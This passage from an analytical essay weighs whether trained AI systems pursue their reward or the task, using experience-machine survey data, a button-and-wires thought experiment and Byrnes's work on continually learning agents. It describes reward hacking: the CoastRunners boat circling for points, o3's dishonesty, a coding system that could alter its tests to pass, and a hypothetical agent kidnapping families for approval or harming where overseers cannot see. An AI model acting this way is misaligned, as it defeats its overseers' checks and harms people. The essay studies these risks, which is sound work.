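The critic's formula swaps the two conditions, putting P(C given R) on top and assigning the 80% to P(C given W). Taken literally, it still gives a maximum of 1.25, but this limits how strongly human caring could support *R*. The critic meant to limit how strongly it could count against *R*, as is clear from the argument's main claim that P(C given R) is fairly high. The critic thought the true update was smaller than 1.25, and that it would shift the odds by less than 10% for a prediction about artificial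 neural networks, which differ from brains in many other ways.

The defender of the human evidence put P(C given R) at about 0.2, which allows a likelihood ratio of up to 5. The defender imagined an ancestor who cared only about the feeling of eating bread, having sex or watching a son's birth. The best way to get those feelings was usually to do the things that caused them, so this ancestor might have had as many surviving children as anyone else.

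The defender also considered two counterarguments. The first is that a person who wanted only rewarding feelings might get them by masturbating and never have children. But masturbation is common, even though selection could seemingly have removed it easily. The second is that other people might notice that such a person did not really care about them. But someone who enjoys seeing friends succeed has good reason to help them, so there might be little for others to notice.

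Another participant asked whether such a parent would die to save the children. The defender answered that the theory probably predicted the parent would not, and conceded that this might count by a factor of two against the view that selection did not favour caring about reality. Applying that factor to the odds behind the estimate of 0.2 raises the estimate to one third and lowers the largest possible ratio to 3.

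| Chance that humans would care about the world even if R were true | Largest possible ratio in favour of W | Highest confidence in W, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 51% |

Nobody has measured the probability in the first column, so choosing a row requires judgement. The low estimate has some support, because our ancestors had no experience machines and few other ways to get the feeling of having a thriving child without actually having one. Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument for parental concern supports a higher estimate. People also learn by imitation and have inborn reflexes. If these helped to make people care about the world, their caring is weaker evidence about reinforcement.

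### How the survey results change the calculation

The calculation takes human caring as a fact, but the surveys found majorities of different sizes. Suppose the possible results of an ideal survey had the following probabilities, which are invented, under each hypothesis.

| Share of people who want contact with reality | Probability if W is true | Probability if R is true | Ratio in favour of W |
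|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| A moderate majority | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Half or fewer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

With these numbers, near-unanimity would double the odds of *W*, while a moderate majority would slightly reduce them. Other numbers would change the ratios, but if *W* predicts near-unanimity, a 58% majority is weaker evidence for *W* than a 95% majority, and may even be evidence against it.

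Most refusal rates for the machine belong in the middle row. The 90% who chose reality in Rowland's equal-pleasure comparison are closer to the top row, but they gave up no pleasure by choosing it. A broader claim, that nearly everyone wants *something* besides sensations, could still belong in the top row. Someone who would enter the machine might still give up a great deal to keep her daughter alive. Refusing the machine is a cleaner example of wanting something besides sensations, but fewer people agree on it.

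Sensitivity to wording weakens the evidence further. Suppose a survey found near-unanimity, but there was a 50% chance that its wording had decided the result, and such wording would produce near-unanimity 40% of the time under either hypothesis. The probability of the result would be 0.5 under *W* and 0.35 under *R*, so the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.4. Also, if refusals drop sharply when the story moves everyone's family into machines, upbringing has not reliably produced a wish to stay out of machines. It may have produced a wish to be with one's family, which leads people to refuse in some versions and accept in others.

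Counting more people does not raise the limit of 1.25, because people are not independent tests of how reinforcement learners turn out. If they were, and each test had that ratio, ten people would multiply the odds by about 9 and a hundred by about 5 billion. But people have nearly the same genes and similar brains, and many grow up with the same stories and rules. If natural selection gave humans some special mechanism for caring about the world, all hundred people probably have it.

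Statisticians use a simple formula for correlated observations. If every pair of *N* observations has correlation ρ, they carry about as much information about the average as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand people are worth just under two. The right value of ρ is unknown here, and surveys of humans cannot supply it, because it depends on how much humans resemble one another compared with all the other learners that could exist. A large survey can show that human development produces a goal in many different homes. It cannot turn one species into many.

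### Whether trained systems want reward or the task

Artificial systems come closer to being separate tests, because engineers can change the reward, the learning method and the surroundings. In a well-known essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learners do not, in general, try to maximise reward. In September 2023 Turner added that the essay was about model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a system's behaviour according to the rewards it has earned, without learning a model of the world to plan with.

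That limit makes the human case harder to use. People plan, at least for important decisions, by imagining what each option would lead to. Critics of Turner's essay argue that a capable planner that understood its reward would pursue it, and that the most dangerous AI systems would also be planners. But Nora plans and still turns down the pill, so planning does not settle whether an agent will pursue its reward, either.

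Other researchers disagreed about which goal a system would tend to acquire from training. One thought it would be hard for a system to adopt reward as a goal because the system observes text or video while working but does not observe reward. Another replied that many training methods explicitly teach a system to predict reward.

The second researcher also pointed out that human evaluators make mistakes. When they do, a system that cares about their judgement will score higher than one that cares only about doing the task, so training should favour the system that cares about their judgement. This researcher thought there was about an even chance that training would find such a system before AI overtook people at alignment research. The first researcher expected systems to care about reward to some extent, but thought the goals that led them to seek power were more likely to concern things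 in the world.

Cheating by trained systems may look like evidence that they want reward. In 2016 OpenAI described a system it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The boat went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In a 2025 discussion of reinforcement learning, participants brought up the dishonesty of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released that year. One expected companies to fix it soon by penalising lying and cheating, just as they reward correct answers in mathematics. Another expected such fixes to work in the cases companies tested but fail in more extreme ones.

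Neither system's behaviour shows that its goal was reward. The designers of the boat game wanted a finished race but rewarded points, so a system whose goal was only points would have acted the same way as one whose goal was reward. Similarly, a coding system that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests might change the tests so that they always report success. Its goal might be the reward or the report of success. To tell these apart, researchers need a case in which the system can get one without the other, just as Nozick's machine offers pleasure without real friends.

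The 2025 discussion included the example of an agent that receives a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The agent understands wiring, so it knows it could also trigger the reward by opening the wall and joining two wires. It could also watch a video of someone pressing the button. Each goal the agent might have predicts a different pattern of choices.

| What the agent wants | Would it want the real button pressed? | Would it settle for the video? | Would it join the wires and ignore the button? |
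|---|---|---|---|
| The sight of the button going down | Yes, if it could watch | Yes | No |
| The button to go down | Yes | No | No |
| The reward | Yes, as a means | No | Yes |

One participant expected the agent to want the button pressed, because button presses had come just before its rewards and it had never tried the wires. Another thought this would hold only if the agent were neither too simple nor too clever. A simple agent would enjoy the video, and a slightly cleverer one would trace the reward back through the wall. The second participant thought people avoid this because natural selection, and perhaps culture, gave them some concern for the world that their own rewards could not have taught them.

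### Agents that go on learning

An agent that had never joined the wires might change its mind after doing it once. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modelled on the brain might behave, examines this problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He distinguishes learning that changes such an agent's beliefs, as when a person learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, from learning that changes its desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

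Byrnes argues that if the second kind of learning never stops, the agent's desires will match its reward more and more closely, including any mistakes in how its designers defined the reward. If the reward depends on people's approval, the agent might eventually kidnap their families to get that approval. His argument is theoretical and concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, so it is not a finding about models such as o3.

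An agent can protect its desires by staying away from experiences that would change them. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. He also imagines a man who has worked for years on nuclear disarmament and refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. The man wants to prevent a war, and the drug would make him stop trying. A person could refuse the experience machine in the same way, since it would give her new wants only after she entered.

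If so, the refusals do not show that the preference would survive experience of the machine. A smoker and someone who has never smoked may know the same facts about cigarettes and want different things. An AI whose developers made it try everything would lose the protection of inexperience. Developers could instead turn off the second kind of learning at some point, but Byrnes thinks doing so for all desires at once would be too crude. The agent's goals would then depend heavily on what it happened to experience first. It would also have to apply old concepts to new situations. For example, a mind that learned to value friends before meeting any simulated ones would have to work out whether simulated friends counted.

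Byrnes offers an explanation of how people avoid both problems, at least with compassion. He imagines a supernatural being who offers him a series of secret bargains. The first button would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him, and save 100,000 people from HIV. He would press it. Days later, the being offers another button, which would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

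An AI that earned reward whenever it broke a rule without being caught would learn to do it more often, and might work up to serious crimes. Byrnes thinks compassion resists this kind of training because the thought of the distant aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. A child's brain learns to recognise other people from their faces, voices and touch. *Thoughts* about others then trigger the same recognition, but the brain updates it only when people are physically present. Getting away with harming someone far away therefore does not teach a person to stop caring.

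Byrnes presents this as a simplified account of how the brain works, and it may be wrong. If it is right, it strengthens the critic's objection, because people would care about distant strangers through a particular mechanism that natural selection could have supplied and that most reinforcement learners might lack. It would also give some support to the reader who began with the child and the dog, because engineers could try to copy the mechanism. They could test it by training two agents that differ only in whether they have the pause in learning, then giving both a chance to gain by doing harm that their overseers could not detect.
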